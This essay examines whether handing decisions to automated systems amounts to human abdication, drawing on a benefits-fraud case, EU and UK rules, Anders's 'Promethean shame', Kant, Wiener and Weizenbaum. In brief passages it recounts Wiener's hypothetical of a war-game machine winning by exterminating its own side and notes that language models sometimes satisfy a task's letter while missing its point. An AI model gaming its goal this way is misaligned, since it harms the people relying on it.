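# Handing decisions to technical systems: the charge of human abdication and the "will to be made"

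## What it means to call delegation an abdication

Some philosophers argue that people give up something they ought to keep when they hand their judgement to technical systems and trust technology to serve human good. The complaint has a long history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, a critical attitude prevailed among philosophers of technology from the late nineteenth century through most of the twentieth. Martin Heidegger, Günther Anders and Jacques Ellul belong to that tradition, most of whose members had little first-hand knowledge of engineering. Writers who make the complaint today usually have in mind programs that score loan applicants, sort job candidates, suggest diagnoses or pick out military targets. Several of them call handing decisions to such programs an abdication. Whether people deserve that accusation depends on what exactly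 they have handed over.

### A benefits officer and a score

In an invented case, a benefits officer opens a family's file. A program has compared the family's declared income with payroll records and computed a fraud score of 87 out of 100. The office treats any score above 80 as grounds for stopping payments. The family has two children and owes rent on Friday. But an employer entered one month's wages twice in the payroll records, an error anyone could find in ten minutes by opening the wage slips. The officer has one button that stops the payments and another that lets them continue.

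She might use the program as a tool. To find out whether the two income figures match, she has it add them up, sees a gap and looks for the cause. The question and the conclusion are both hers, and if she gets it wrong, nobody will blame the program's arithmetic. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of drivers in partly automated cars, starts from the same contrast between simple tools, whose users we can hold solely responsible, and automated systems, which may leave it unclear who is responsible.

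Or she might treat the 87 as advice, like a note from a colleague who is often right. She would weigh it against the wage slips and could explain afterwards why she agreed or disagreed.

Delegation goes further. It means giving a decision to another agent or a system while remaining able to direct it, check it and take the decision back. Suppose the office lets the program stop payments by itself above 80. The office chose the threshold and can change it, officers review a sample of cases every week and can restore a payment the same day, and the head of the office answers for mistakes. Nobody reads this family's file before the money stops, and the arrangement may be a bad one, but the office has not given up the decision. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating tasks to AI agents, programs that carry out work on someone's behalf, assigns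 authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work, and so raises the question of who is accountable for the result. Braun (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that not delegating must remain a real option, even where a cost-benefit analysis favours the machine.

Abdication means giving a decision away and giving up the ability or willingness to direct it, check it or answer for it. The officer sees a score of 87 and presses stop. When the mother telephones, the officer cannot say what the score is based on, does not open the wage slips, and tells her that the system has decided.

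An officer who accepts a system's score makes the same click whether she weighed it as advice or abdicated the decision. The paperwork may even look better if she abdicated, since an officer who never hesitates clears more files. It is also easy to accuse the wrong person. If the office allots three minutes to a file and reprimands anyone who overrules the score, the officer never had the decision to give away, and any abdication happened higher up.

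Philosophers disagree about when delegation becomes abdication, and whether there is any acceptable middle ground between using a tool and abdicating. Mühlhoff (2026), in *What does "delegation" mean in LLM use*, sorts uses of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, by how much judgement the user hands over and how much control the user keeps over the knowledge the model draws on. He considers only tool use defensible, and argues that delegation threatens to become "moral abdication" when users no longer judge independently or cannot justify the outcome. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, allows more. Yao argues that citizens delegate lawmaking to representatives without abdicating, so long as they can still understand, criticise and replace them. Delegation becomes abdication when people lose the capacity to set the ends, give reasons, contest a result,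 refuse or revise the arrangement, or take part in the practice. The office that samples cases and restores payments could satisfy Yao but probably not Mühlhoff, since for most families no human judges the case before the money stops.

### Automation, over-reliance and control

Automated decision-making is the use of a technical system to reach, or largely settle, a decision about a person or an action. The system can be as simple as a fixed rule that stops payments above 80, with no artificial intelligence involved. "Largely settle" is contentious because it includes cases where a person still makes the final decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes this broad view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It considers a decision automated in effect if an operator accepts an output mainly because an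 automated system produced it. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, and treated the scoring itself as the automated decision. A bank made the final decision on each loan, but it would turn down an applicant with a poor score "in almost all cases", as the law firm TLT explains in *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*.

British usage is narrower. The data protection regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), reserves the term for solely automated decisions with significant effects. For law enforcement, the statutory provisions headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as since amended, count a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The narrow definition therefore raises the same difficulty as the broad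 one, because somebody has to judge whether the officer's click counts as meaningful involvement.

Human involvement in a decision can mean too little when the person over-relies on the system, following its output although her own judgement or other evidence should have led her to reject it. Agreeing with the system is not in itself a sign of over-reliance. An officer who follows a fraud score after checking the wage slips and finding real fraud has relied on it properly. In *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), the French data protection authority, CNIL, warns of the opposite fault, in which decision-makers reject a system's suggestions on principle, and notes that human intervention can make outcomes worse.

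People have meaningful human control over a system when they can understand, influence and answer for what it does, rather than merely approve it. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain why a person's presence is not enough. Someone whose task is to press a button whenever a light comes on is "in the loop", yet has neither the information nor the options to change what matters. Even a person whose action makes a real difference may lack control if she cannot respond properly under the circumstances or does not know what the system can and cannot do. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), control likewise requires understanding how the system reaches its decisions, as well as having the authority to operate it.

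Whether people keep control over a decision is a separate question from whether their control produces good results. The EDPS combines the two when it uses "meaningful" for oversight that improves the quality of decisions. An officer can understand a family's score, overrule it, answer for having done so, and be wrong. She has control, but the family would have done better without it. A definition that combines the two questions settles in advance much of what defenders and critics of automation disagree about.

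### Two senses of the "will to be made"

The strongest version of the charge concerns what people want. "Will to be made" is a convenient label for it, not an established philosophical term. The phrase has two senses, which the verb "to make" makes easy to confuse.

In one sense, the "will to be made" is the wish to be a designed product. This is close to what Günther Anders called Promethean shame, which Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026) describes as the shame of "having been born instead of made". On the reading in Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism*, modern people measure their worth against machines that work flawlessly, while knowing that they can never fully be products themselves.

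In the other sense, the "will to be made" is the wish to have one's decisions made for one. Noema's essay *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* warns that people may come to rely on AI to decide for them rather than just assist them, and argues that a political culture in which experts make the daily decisions has already prepared them to do so. The worry applies even if no one is ashamed of having been born.

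The step from the first wish to the second needs an argument, and two are available. The conceptual argument is that a designer gives a product its purpose, so anyone who wishes to be a product wishes, among other things, for direction from outside. But people rarely want everything that being a product involves. The officer might envy the program its speed and its freedom from bad days without wanting somebody else to set her purposes. The psychological argument is that people who feel inferior to machines come to distrust their own judgement, and so defer. That may well be true of some people, but shame can also drive people to train harder, to compete with the machine or to avoid it, so anyone who makes the argument has to show that deference is the usual result.

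The inference is even weaker in the other direction. The officer's deference to the score is poor evidence that she wishes to be a product, since she may be tired, afraid of blame, or convinced (perhaps correctly) that the program catches more fraud than she does.

### Five claims and the evidence for each

The charge of abdication combines five claims about delegation. The motive claim is that people want relief from deciding. The capacity claim is that their judgement declines once they stop using it. The control claim is that the human in charge is in charge only in name. The responsibility claim is that nobody is accountable when the system does harm. The value claim is that people lose something valuable even if outcomes improve.

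Psychologists can test the motive claim. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman had participants divide $10 between themselves and another person to study whether people believe they can shed some responsibility for a morally sensitive choice by using AI as their agent. Survey participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) distinguished how much work an AI should do from who should have authority over consequential decisions, and they valued taking part in some activities for their own sake. This is evidence against a general wish to be relieved of decisions, though people do not always act in line with their survey answers. Identifying the motive from behavior is harder, because someone who hands over a decision because the machine is more accurate behaves exactly like someone who wants to be rid of it. To separate the two, researchers would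 have to offer a system that decides no better than the participant and see who still hands over the decision. Even a clear result would establish only what people want, not whether deciding for oneself has any worth.

The natural way to test the capacity claim is to compare how well officers judge files unaided before the program arrives and after a year or two of using it. An experiment lasting an afternoon cannot detect a decline that takes years. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends something similar as routine practice, testing operators periodically without the system. A falling score would show that a skill had faded, but not whether the loss mattered. Most people, as Yao remarks, no longer navigate by the stars or calculate with logarithm tables. The critic must also show that people need the lost skill, for example because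 only someone who can still read a wage slip will notice that the program has misread it.

Much of the evidence on control comes from office records, which show how long officers spend on each file, whether they have authority to overrule the score, how often they do so, and what happens to officers who do. The rate of agreement is the easiest of these figures to misread. An officer who confirms 98 suspensions in 100 may be approving everything except two files that caught her eye, or she may be working carefully with a score that is right 98 times in 100. Planting files with known errors helps to distinguish these cases, and the same checklist includes simulated anomalies for this purpose. Such records cannot establish that real control would have served families better, or that the officer is the one to blame for its absence.

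The responsibility claim is partly factual and partly moral. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) gives the usual philosophical definition of a responsibility gap, a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Court files and inquiries show who paid, who resigned and who could explain the decision, but whether the right person answered for it is a moral question. Tomašev and colleagues warn against placing people in a chain of decisions merely to absorb liability, which would close the gap only formally and be unjust to the officer. The law can also close a gap without settling the moral question. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some forms of liability require only a simple causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The agency could therefore compensate the family in full even if nobody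 was at fault.

Measuring a system's accuracy cannot refute the value claim, because its defenders grant the accuracy. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that leaving high-stakes decisions to AI risks degrading human dignity even where the system always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. The argument concerns relationships that already carry obligations, such as those of judges and doctors, and the loss falls on both the people who hand over the decision and those it affects. The evidence on this claim consists of arguments and considered judgements about cases. A survey in which most families demanded a human decision would show that they care about having one, but not that they are right to, and a survey with the opposite result would not show that Susienka is wrong. Even if the claim is true, it does not establish how much the loss matters. A family that keeps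 its home because a machine caught an officer's mistake may consider the loss small.

The conditions these claims describe often reinforce one another. Officers who lose the skill of reading a file, for example, will find it harder to control the program that reads it for them. Still, none of the claims entails another. If an officer strongly wants to decide but has only three minutes per file, the control claim holds and the motive claim fails. The reverse is true if she longs to be rid of the decision but her supervisor makes her check every wage slip. An officer's control can also be nominal without creating a responsibility gap, if a minister knowingly set up the system, understood its error rate and can fairly answer for it. Yao describes a further possibility, in which specialists keep their skills, the system performs well and a formal route of appeal exists, yet the people involved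 no longer have the judgement to make a challenge effective.

The value claim can be true even if all the others are false. An office's staff might like deciding, keep their skills sharp, be able to stop the program at any moment and answer for every error, yet let the program handle this family's file because it is better at it. Susienka could still object that the family was owed a person's decision. The value claim can also be false when others are true. If the same program sorted the office's post, the clerks might be glad to be rid of the job and soon forget how to do it, but it is hard to see what they would have lost of any value.

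## Günther Anders on the wish to be made and not born

The fullest account of a wish to be made comes from Günther Anders (1902–1992), a German-Jewish philosopher who studied with Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger and was Hannah Arendt's first husband. He fled Germany in 1933, lived in the United States for fourteen years and settled in Vienna in 1950 (Dawsey, *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, 2026). His essay on Promethean shame opens a book he published in German in 1956. Christopher John Müller included an English version of the essay in *Prometheanism* (2016), but the whole book did not appear in English until 2025, in Müller's translation, *The Obsolescence of the Human*.

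### The visitor who hid his hands

In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, Anders (1956) starts from diary entries he wrote in California in March 1942. He had toured a technical exhibition with an acquaintance he calls T. Whenever one of the complicated machines started up, T. lowered his eyes and fell silent. He kept his hands behind his back, as if ashamed to have brought such clumsy, outdated tools among the machines. He did not speak again until long after they had left.

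Anders concluded that T. really was ashamed, and that the cause was his origin. Engineers had calculated the machines down to the last detail, while T. owed his existence to conception and birth, which nobody calculates. In an entry two days later, Anders distinguished this shame from the pride of the nineteenth-century self-made man, who wanted to owe everything to himself. T. was ashamed of not having been made at all, even by someone else, because it placed him below everything that comes out of a factory.

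When Anders read these entries aloud, some listeners told him that this was just the old complaint that industry turns people into things. He disagreed, because T. was ashamed of *not* being a thing. T. had taken the machines' side and, in the English version that Desperado Philosophy quotes, despised himself "in the same way that things would despise him if they could".

### A faulty construction

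An American air force instructor once told his cadets that the human being, as nature had produced it, was a "faulty construction". Anders takes the remark seriously even if the instructor was joking. Nobody constructed human beings, so only someone who already judges everything as a device could call them badly constructed. But from that standpoint the instructor has a point. Engineers keep rebuilding the aircraft, while the pilot has much the same body as a cave-dweller. The pilot's body is the rigid part here and limits how high the aircraft can fly, although we like to think of things as rigid and of ourselves as adaptable.

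"Human engineering", a phrase Anders uses in English, is the attempt to correct the fault. Experimenters put a person in a freezing installation, a low-pressure chamber or a centrifuge. They look for the most the body can bear, train the person until that becomes tolerable, and then push the limit further. The aircraft's requirements determine what they try to turn the body into. Anders sees a moral reversal in this. A generation earlier, educators had said that a person's talents deserved development. Now people feel the same about machines. They think that a device ought to do whatever it could do, and that humans have a duty to become fit for it.

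Anders objects to our changing ourselves for the sake of our devices, because we then stop being our own measure and give up some of our freedom. He says outright that he has no objection to changing human beings as such, and that nothing is good merely because it exists.

The second fault Anders discusses is that each person is perishable and unique. In a Californian hospital he visited a dying man who complained that the doctors could not preserve people as one preserves fruit, and had no "spare men" in stock. The man's last words to him were "Isn't it a shame?" Anders connects this with the modern passion for photographs, which let people exist in many copies, at least as pictures. But he declines to say that everyone positively wants to be a mass product. He writes that people want to stop being unique in the way they want not to die, without any clear idea of what they would like instead.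 This is a large concession for a theory that people have a "will to be made".

If humans are the weak part of a system, the obvious improvement is to remove them. Anders wrote elsewhere that utopian thinking had replaced the goal of the best state with that of the best machine, and that the best machine would make human participation unnecessary. In a passage that Political Theology Network quotes, he describes computers that "whirr and hum and assume responsibility while humans stand by", grateful and with clean hands. This ideal differs from human engineering because the people beside the computer leave the work and the decision to it, while the cadet in the centrifuge wants to take part and trains for it.

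### The gap between making and imagining

Unlike Promethean shame, which is a feeling, the Promethean gap is a mismatch between human abilities. Compact's *Gunther Anders the Philosopher at the End of the World* describes it as the "growing asynchronicity between the human and the world of their own products". People can build a hydrogen bomb but cannot picture what it would do, and they can bomb hundreds of thousands to death but cannot mourn that many or feel matching remorse. Anders finds the same mismatch between knowledge and conscience, and between the machine and the body that has to work with it. In Dawsey's account, the mismatch arises because human faculties differ in capacity. Production seems to have no limit, but imagination, feeling and the sense of responsibility do.

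Anders mentions a bomber pilot, reported on in the American press, who tried after the war to grasp what he had done. He failed and withdrew to a monastery, and a year later the papers quoted him as saying "I still don't get it". The case is useful because the pilot could not take in the bombing even though he wanted to answer for it rather than be rid of his responsibility.

The gap supports the charge of abdication better than the shame does, because it does not require anyone to feel inferior to a machine. Someone who cannot imagine what an order will do will struggle to answer for it, even if she is willing. But the gap is not by itself an argument against letting machines decide. A defender of automation could say that if people cannot feel the difference between a thousand deaths and a hundred thousand, a program that at least counts them correctly is part of the remedy. Anders preferred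 to train people. Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* describes his call for new "spiritual exercises", modeled on those of Ignatius of Loyola, to teach us to comprehend what we can now do.

### General MacArthur and the "electronic brain"

Anders believed that a machine had publicly humiliated General Douglas MacArthur. He writes that early in the Korean War, MacArthur proposed measures that could have set off a third world war. His superiors took the decision away from him, but instead of making it themselves they gave it to an "Electric Brain". They fed it economic data about the United States and the enemy. It could take only quantities, so deaths and ruined countries counted as profits or losses, and nobody asked whether the war would be just. Within seconds the machine calculated that a wider war would be bad business. MacArthur's military career was over,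 and he became president of an office-machine company. Anders suggests, as possible "Philosophy Fiction", that MacArthur took the job to get revenge on the machines.

Anders tells everything except the revenge as fact and treats it as common knowledge. Political Theology Network repeats the story on his authority and names no other source. The standard history includes no such machine. MacArthur wanted to carry the war into China after Chinese troops entered Korea in late 1950. President Truman wanted to keep it limited, and in April 1951 he dismissed MacArthur, who had publicly opposed that policy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the dismissal, and senators spent weeks questioning MacArthur and his superiors about it. The detail about the job is roughly right, since MacArthur became chairman of Remington Rand, which made typewriters and computers. Some office in Washington may have calculated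 what a wider war would cost, but that would be very different from letting a computer make the final decision. As history records it, the affair was nearly the opposite of an abdication, because an elected president made the decision and officials defended it in their own names.

Anders's claim that humanity here demoted itself in public for the first time is false if the event did not happen. But a machine that accepts only quantities would still leave out the question of justice, whether or not anybody used one in 1951. Anders also argues that whoever shifts responsibility from another person to a device shifts their own along with it, and a made-up case would illustrate that just as well. A critic could dispute both of these points by imagining officials who treat the calculation as advice and discuss justice separately.

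Even if the story were true, it would be poor evidence that shame makes people defer to machines. In Anders's telling, the officials consult the machine because they think that only objects are objective. Their deference then humiliates MacArthur, so the shame is a result of the deference, not its cause. MacArthur himself goes off to rule over machines instead of deferring to them.

### From admiration to deference

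Anders does not set out his argument in order, but a reader who wants to get from the exhibition to the electronic brain needs something like these steps:

1. People admire their products, which are faster, stronger, more exact and easier to replace than they are.
2. They judge themselves by the same standards and become ashamed of having been born.
3. They try to make themselves more like products.
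4. They let products decide for them, since a well-made thing must judge better than a badly made one.

Anders rejects the objection that people should feel proud of machines because people built them. He replies that ninety-nine people in a hundred had no part in inventing a computer. Factory workers make small pieces of a product and cannot recognise themselves in the result, and everyone else sees it in a shop window, often at a price they cannot afford. When people first see a computer at work, he says, they murmur "My God, what it can do!" and do not congratulate themselves.

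That is a good answer about pride, but it does not explain shame. People can marvel at a crane without thinking less of themselves. They feel ashamed only if they accept the crane's strengths as the standard for a human being. Anders sees this, and he analyses shame in general at length in the essay. He says that shame requires an authority whose standard the ashamed person shares, and that people are ashamed of what they cannot help precisely because they cannot help it. People cannot help being born, so shame at being born is a coherent emotion, and some people may feel it.

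Whether many people feel Promethean shame is harder to say. T. may have lowered his eyes because he was bored. When listeners objected that they had never observed such shame, Anders answered that shame conceals itself, often behind a show of indifference. He is right about shame, but his reply makes the theory hard to test, because lowered eyes and a confident stare would both count as evidence for it.

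The evidence for imitation is better, since the training chambers and the assembly line both existed. Anders describes a worker new to the line who has to concentrate hard on becoming automatic and pull himself together in order *not* to act as himself. When he falls behind, or badly wants to scratch an itch, he discovers a leftover self that no other part of the machine has. Anders interprets his dismay as shame. But the worker also has a foreman to answer to and a wage to earn. The cadets entered the low-pressure chamber because the air force sent them, and because a pilot who faints at altitude may die. People in their position would make themselves machine-like whether or not they admired machines.

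The step from shame to deference is the weakest. None of the ashamed people in the essay takes it: T. hides his hands, the cadets train, and MacArthur seeks command. The nearest thing to deference is a man devoted to human engineering who, when asked what will become of him as a human being, jerks his thumb over his shoulder and says that this is somebody else's business. Anders compares him to patients who would rather not know how ill they are because that is the doctor's affair, though these patients are deferring to a human being, not a technical system. The man's attitude is a form of abdication, but it does not come from shame. Anders explains it by specialisation, which teaches people to regard any curiosity beyond their own job as a breach of duty.

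The step looks no stronger when applied to present-day AI. Political Theology Network observes that people faced with a chatbot, or even a spell checker, "go blank" and defer almost automatically to what they take to be more accurate, faster, better and certainly easier. Any of those reasons would lead someone to defer even if they had never felt ashamed of being born, as would the benefits officer's tiredness or fear of blame. To support his argument, Anders needs an officer who has plenty of time, nothing to fear and good reason to trust her own reading of the file, but who still defers because the other opinion came from a machine. Such officers may exist, but his essay gives no example.

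### Arendt, Dupuy and Babich

Two years after Anders's book, Hannah Arendt opened *The Human Condition* with a similar thought. Scientists, she wrote, promise a future man who rebels against human existence as it has been given, "a free gift from nowhere (secularly speaking)", and wants to exchange it for something he has made himself. But his motive is almost the reverse of the one Anders described, because he wants to be the maker. In his diary, Anders had contrasted this older, prouder attitude with T.'s. Taken by itself, it would lead people to keep more decisions in their own hands, and Arendt feared that they would use that power to start processes they could neither control nor undo.

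The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy connects the pride with the shame in Metanexus' *Cybernetics Is An Antihumanism*. He discusses the programme to merge nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, whose champions openly rebel against death. Dupuy thinks they are also rebelling, less visibly, against having come into the world for no reason. He draws on Jean-Paul Sartre's argument that a free being would like to be its own foundation, but only things simply are what they are. A person who had made himself completely would therefore be a thing, and no longer free. The same paradox affects the engineering. To gain the power to redesign people, we first have to regard them as objects that anyone can reshape, which leaves it unclear in whose name, or by what standard, we should use that power.

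Dupuy also describes a way of losing control that involves no shame. Engineers who want to build self-organising systems, he argues, count themselves successful only if the system surprises them. He quotes Kevin Kelly's remark that a technology's power is proportional to its "inherent out-of-controlness". If so, people will give up control of their creations on purpose. As an account of what some engineers want, this is more believable than T.'s embarrassment. But wanting to be surprised doesn't amount to abdication, since a chemist may hope for a molecule she would never have thought of and still insist on testing it before anyone takes it.

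Babette Babich comes closest to speaking of a "will to be made", in an essay for the Hannah Arendt Center. On her reading of Anders, "our desire is to be manufactured, to be fabricated, to be a product", perhaps with a serial number, so that we could replace whatever breaks and upgrade the rest. She finds the same desire in the inventor Ray Kurzweil's hope of becoming one with the digital realm, and remarks that Kurzweil sells technology. She also stresses the moral side of Anders's essay, in which the question of what ought to be done passes from the person to the gadget.

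Anders wrote in 1942 of a desire to become a product. The phrase "will to be made" appears in none of these passages, and "will" would be too strong for what he describes. He calls complete union with the apparatus a mere dream, and he says the wish for many copies of oneself has no positive content. Babich's sentence leaves out these reservations and attributes to everyone a desire that Anders inferred from a few people's behaviour.

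### Exaggeration, anecdote and "the human"

Anders admits that he exaggerates, and *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, by Christian Fuchs, counts exaggeration among his philosophical methods. Anders argues that some things are invisible until someone magnifies them, as with a microscope or telescope. Human feelings change more slowly than machines, so the changes he wants to describe are half finished. He extrapolates from them and describes the result as if it had already happened.

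This is a fair defence of drawing attention to something, but a weaker defence of believing it. An astronomer can test her telescope by pointing it at a distant tower and walking over to check what she saw, but a reader of Anders has no similar way to tell whether one person in ten feels Promethean shame or nine in ten. Grigenti, in *Günther Anders*, summarises it as an increasingly widespread feeling, which is a claim about how many people have it. The evidence consists of a visitor to an exhibition, a dying man, an instructor's quip and a rumour about a general. Anders also reads jazz dancing as a cult in which the dancers surrender themselves to the machine, but he apparently did not ask any dancers about it.

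Critics on the left object that Anders treats "the human" as a single subject. Dawsey, who admires the book, complains that Anders blames mechanisation where he should blame capitalism, and that he loses sight of the conflict between workers and owners by describing a general human failure. In *The Promethean Gap*, Alberto Toscano similarly proposes to supplement Anders with Marx's account of how machinery comes to overwhelm living labour. This objection matters most to a charge of abdication because it concerns who abdicated. Anders asked who "we" were when someone credited humanity with building the machines, and he should have asked the same question before accusing humanity of surrendering to them. In his own story, the officials who consult the electronic brain have a choice that the soldiers whose lives depend on its answer do not.

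His defenders reply that he never meant to excuse anyone. *Technological Totalitarianism*, an essay for Political Theology Network, denies that he was a determinist, since he criticised people, himself included, for complying with technology as much as he criticised the technology. In a 1964 open letter to Klaus Eichmann, son of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, Anders argued that the genocide had needed the complicity or ignorance of many Eichmanns. That answers the charge of fatalism but does less to answer the complaint about the single subject, because blaming everyone who lives in a machine-like world does little to show who could have acted otherwise. Dawsey defends Anders more selectively. He thinks that Anders's analysis of the human faculties has outlasted the television sets and early computers that prompted it, and he asks readers to take it seriously while arguing with the rest.

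The most useful reply concerns the standard by which people judge themselves. Anders objected to products that outgrow human needs and then become the standard for human beings. He did not object to artificial things in general, Political Theology Network points out, since human beings have always needed them to survive. Put this way, his criticism no longer depends on anyone's secret wishes. An office can take the program's speed as its standard and allow its officers three minutes a file, even if none of them has ever wished to be a program.

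## Arguments that judgement and responsibility cannot be handed over

Anders traced people's deference to shame. Immanuel Kant had already blamed laziness and cowardice in his 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* He defines immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. People are responsible for their own immaturity if they have the understanding and lack only the courage to use it. Kant's complaint, like every later argument of this kind, raises the question of whether it would still hold if the guide were always right.

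### Kant and the doctor who judges my diet

In "What Is Enlightenment?", Kant writes that it is "so convenient to be immature". People who have a book to understand for them, a spiritual adviser to act as their conscience and a doctor to judge their diet need not think, as long as they can pay. Kant says that people grow fond of this condition, which is an early form of the motive claim. He also gives an early form of the capacity claim when he says that they become unable to think for themselves, because they have never practised and their guardians keep warning them that it is dangerous to try.

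Kant objects that the patient who lets a doctor decide his diet has stopped thinking. The objection holds even if the doctor's advice is good, so it would still apply if a program always recommended the right diet. It is less clear what the patient should do instead, since Kant can hardly want everyone to study medicine. He comes closest to an answer when he says that a man may put off enlightening himself for a limited time but may never renounce it. A patient who trusts the doctor this year, but could still question the diet next year, has only put it off.

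Kant assures his readers that people would learn to walk "after a few falls". This argument for learning from mistakes is much stronger for decisions about one's own life than for decisions about other people's. When a benefits officer learns to read files by misreading them, the family bears the harm. Fraud scores, loan scores and diagnoses all concern other people too.

Kant's essay "What Is Enlightenment?" gives surprisingly little support to officials who want to use their own judgement at work, and anyone who quotes it against automated offices has to address this. Kant says that people in civil posts must sometimes behave passively, as parts of a machine that the government uses for public ends. A soldier must obey an order without quibbling, though he may publish his criticisms of it as a scholar. By this standard, an office may tell its staff to follow an automated fraud score, as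 long as they remain free to criticise the score in print.

Kant calls immaturity self-incurred, yet he describes people whose guardians never let them try to think for themselves. Johann Georg Hamann, a philosopher who knew Kant well, objected in a 1784 letter that the guardians were the guilty ones. By the same reasoning, an office that gives its staff three minutes per file is to blame when they defer to a technical system.

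### Wiener on literal machines and convenient ones

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave two arguments against leaving grave decisions to machines. One is about the mistakes machines make, and the other is about people's reasons for using them. Both recur in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) and *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), and they are easy to confuse because he moves quickly between them.

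To explain the mistakes, Wiener retells W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". A couple use a magic talisman to wish for £200. A man then comes from the factory where their son works, tells them that their son has died in an accident, and offers them £200 in sympathy. Wiener concludes that magic grants what people ask for, whether or not they intend it. He expected learning machines to follow instructions just as literally. If generals set one to win a war game, it will win even by exterminating its own side, unless they have included survival in the definition of victory. He thought the United States and the Soviet Union might be exploring the use of such machines to determine when to launch nuclear weapons, and nobody had fought a war of that kind from which to learn what the definition of victory should include.

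People usually make up for wording their wishes badly by watching what happens and changing course in time. Wiener was most afraid of machines that nobody can inspect until they have finished. He wrote that he would hate to ride in a self-steering car without a handle for taking over when it headed for a tree.

This argument would not apply to a machine that understood what the parents in "The Monkey's Paw" meant, since it would find the £200 elsewhere or report that it could not. Present-day language models handle loosely worded requests far better than anything Wiener had seen, though they too sometimes satisfy the letter of a task and miss its point. The parents would still have to find out whether their talisman understands them before it does harm, and until they know, they need a way to intervene. The argument therefore counts against abdication, but it allows delegation wherever people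 can intervene effectively.

Wiener's argument about motives would hold even for a machine that never misunderstood anyone. He thought people often want to escape personal responsibility for a dangerous decision, so they place it on chance, on superiors whose policies they cannot question, or on a device they do not fully understand but presume to be objective. For example, shipwrecked sailors draw lots to decide whom to eat first, and whoever supplies a firing squad mixes some blanks with the live cartridges. Adolf Eichmann's lawyers relied on the same shifting of responsibility, and Wiener expected the official who starts the last nuclear war to soothe his conscience that way too.

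Lots and blank cartridges do not judge anything, so the people who use them cannot be seeking a more accurate decision. People who use an accurate program may be seeking exactly that, which makes it harder to tell whether they also want to escape responsibility, and Wiener admitted that the motive is hard to establish in any concrete case. His examples also differ more than he allows. The sailors may have picked the fairest procedure open to them, and they can answer for that choice, whereas the blanks change only what each soldier can tell himself. Eichmann's conviction shows that people may wish to pass on their responsibility without managing to do so. Wiener knew this, and wrote in the earlier book that someone who throws his responsibility on a machine will find it "coming back seated on the whirlwind".

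Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham named a version of this manoeuvre "agency laundering" in 2019. As Westenberg explains in *The Art of Agency Laundering*, a person who is already responsible inserts a process, credits it with neutrality or expertise, and then treats it as responsible for the result. This works only while everyone forgets that somebody requested the model, paid for it and gave it authority. The person remains responsible even when the model is accurate. A correct fraud score is a good reason to stop a payment, but the head of the office must still be the one to give that reason.

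Wiener discusses the wish to escape responsibility in his description of the "gadget worshiper", a type of engineer or manager who admires machines for their speed and accuracy. This man surrounds himself with meek subordinates and welcomes machines because they never talk back. *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery*, published in Technology and Society, quotes Wiener's remark that people with a "power complex" find "the mechanization of man a simple way to realize their ambitions". Wiener adds that gadget-minded people expect machines to relieve them of difficult thinking. He calls this an illusion, because whoever designs a goal-seeking machine has to foresee every step. This supports the motive claim, but it does not show a wish to be directed, since a gadget worshiper may want less blame and less thinking and still want to give the orders.

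### Weizenbaum, McCarthy and the machine therapist

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the subject through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements back into questions. The program needed little code, yet Berry's *The Limits of Computation* counts it among the most influential ever written. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. The reaction of specialists in psychiatry alarmed him more. According to Spectrum Computing's *Idle Worship*, he was horrified that they were considering such programs as replacements for human therapists.

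His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) distinguishes deciding from choosing. Deciding is calculation, which a programmer can in principle write out. Choosing takes judgement and draws on what a person values and has lived through. In the benefits office, comparing 87 with 80 is deciding. Someone who concludes that a family with two children should go without money because of a suspicious score has made a choice, even if it took little time.

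Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, took the book's subject to be the immorality of giving computers work that only humans ought to do. Weizenbaum wrote that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain, and he granted that it might reach correct decisions in a court or a psychiatric clinic. But he objected that it would reach them on grounds no human being should accept, because it learns about the world differently from someone who has grown up among people. He thought that, however great its intelligence became, it would always be alien with respect to some human affairs.

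John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's laboratory for it, wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) complained that McCarthy falsely attributed to him the claim that computers cannot reason as powerfully as humans, and kept tracing the book to "new left" politics. The two agreed that computers should not do what nobody should do. They disagreed about psychotherapy, which both thought people should sometimes practise. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with a machine therapist if it cured its patients.

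Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm it did in the process. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. He wrote that many surgeons, after years of cutting and sewing, end up seeing everyone that way, including themselves.

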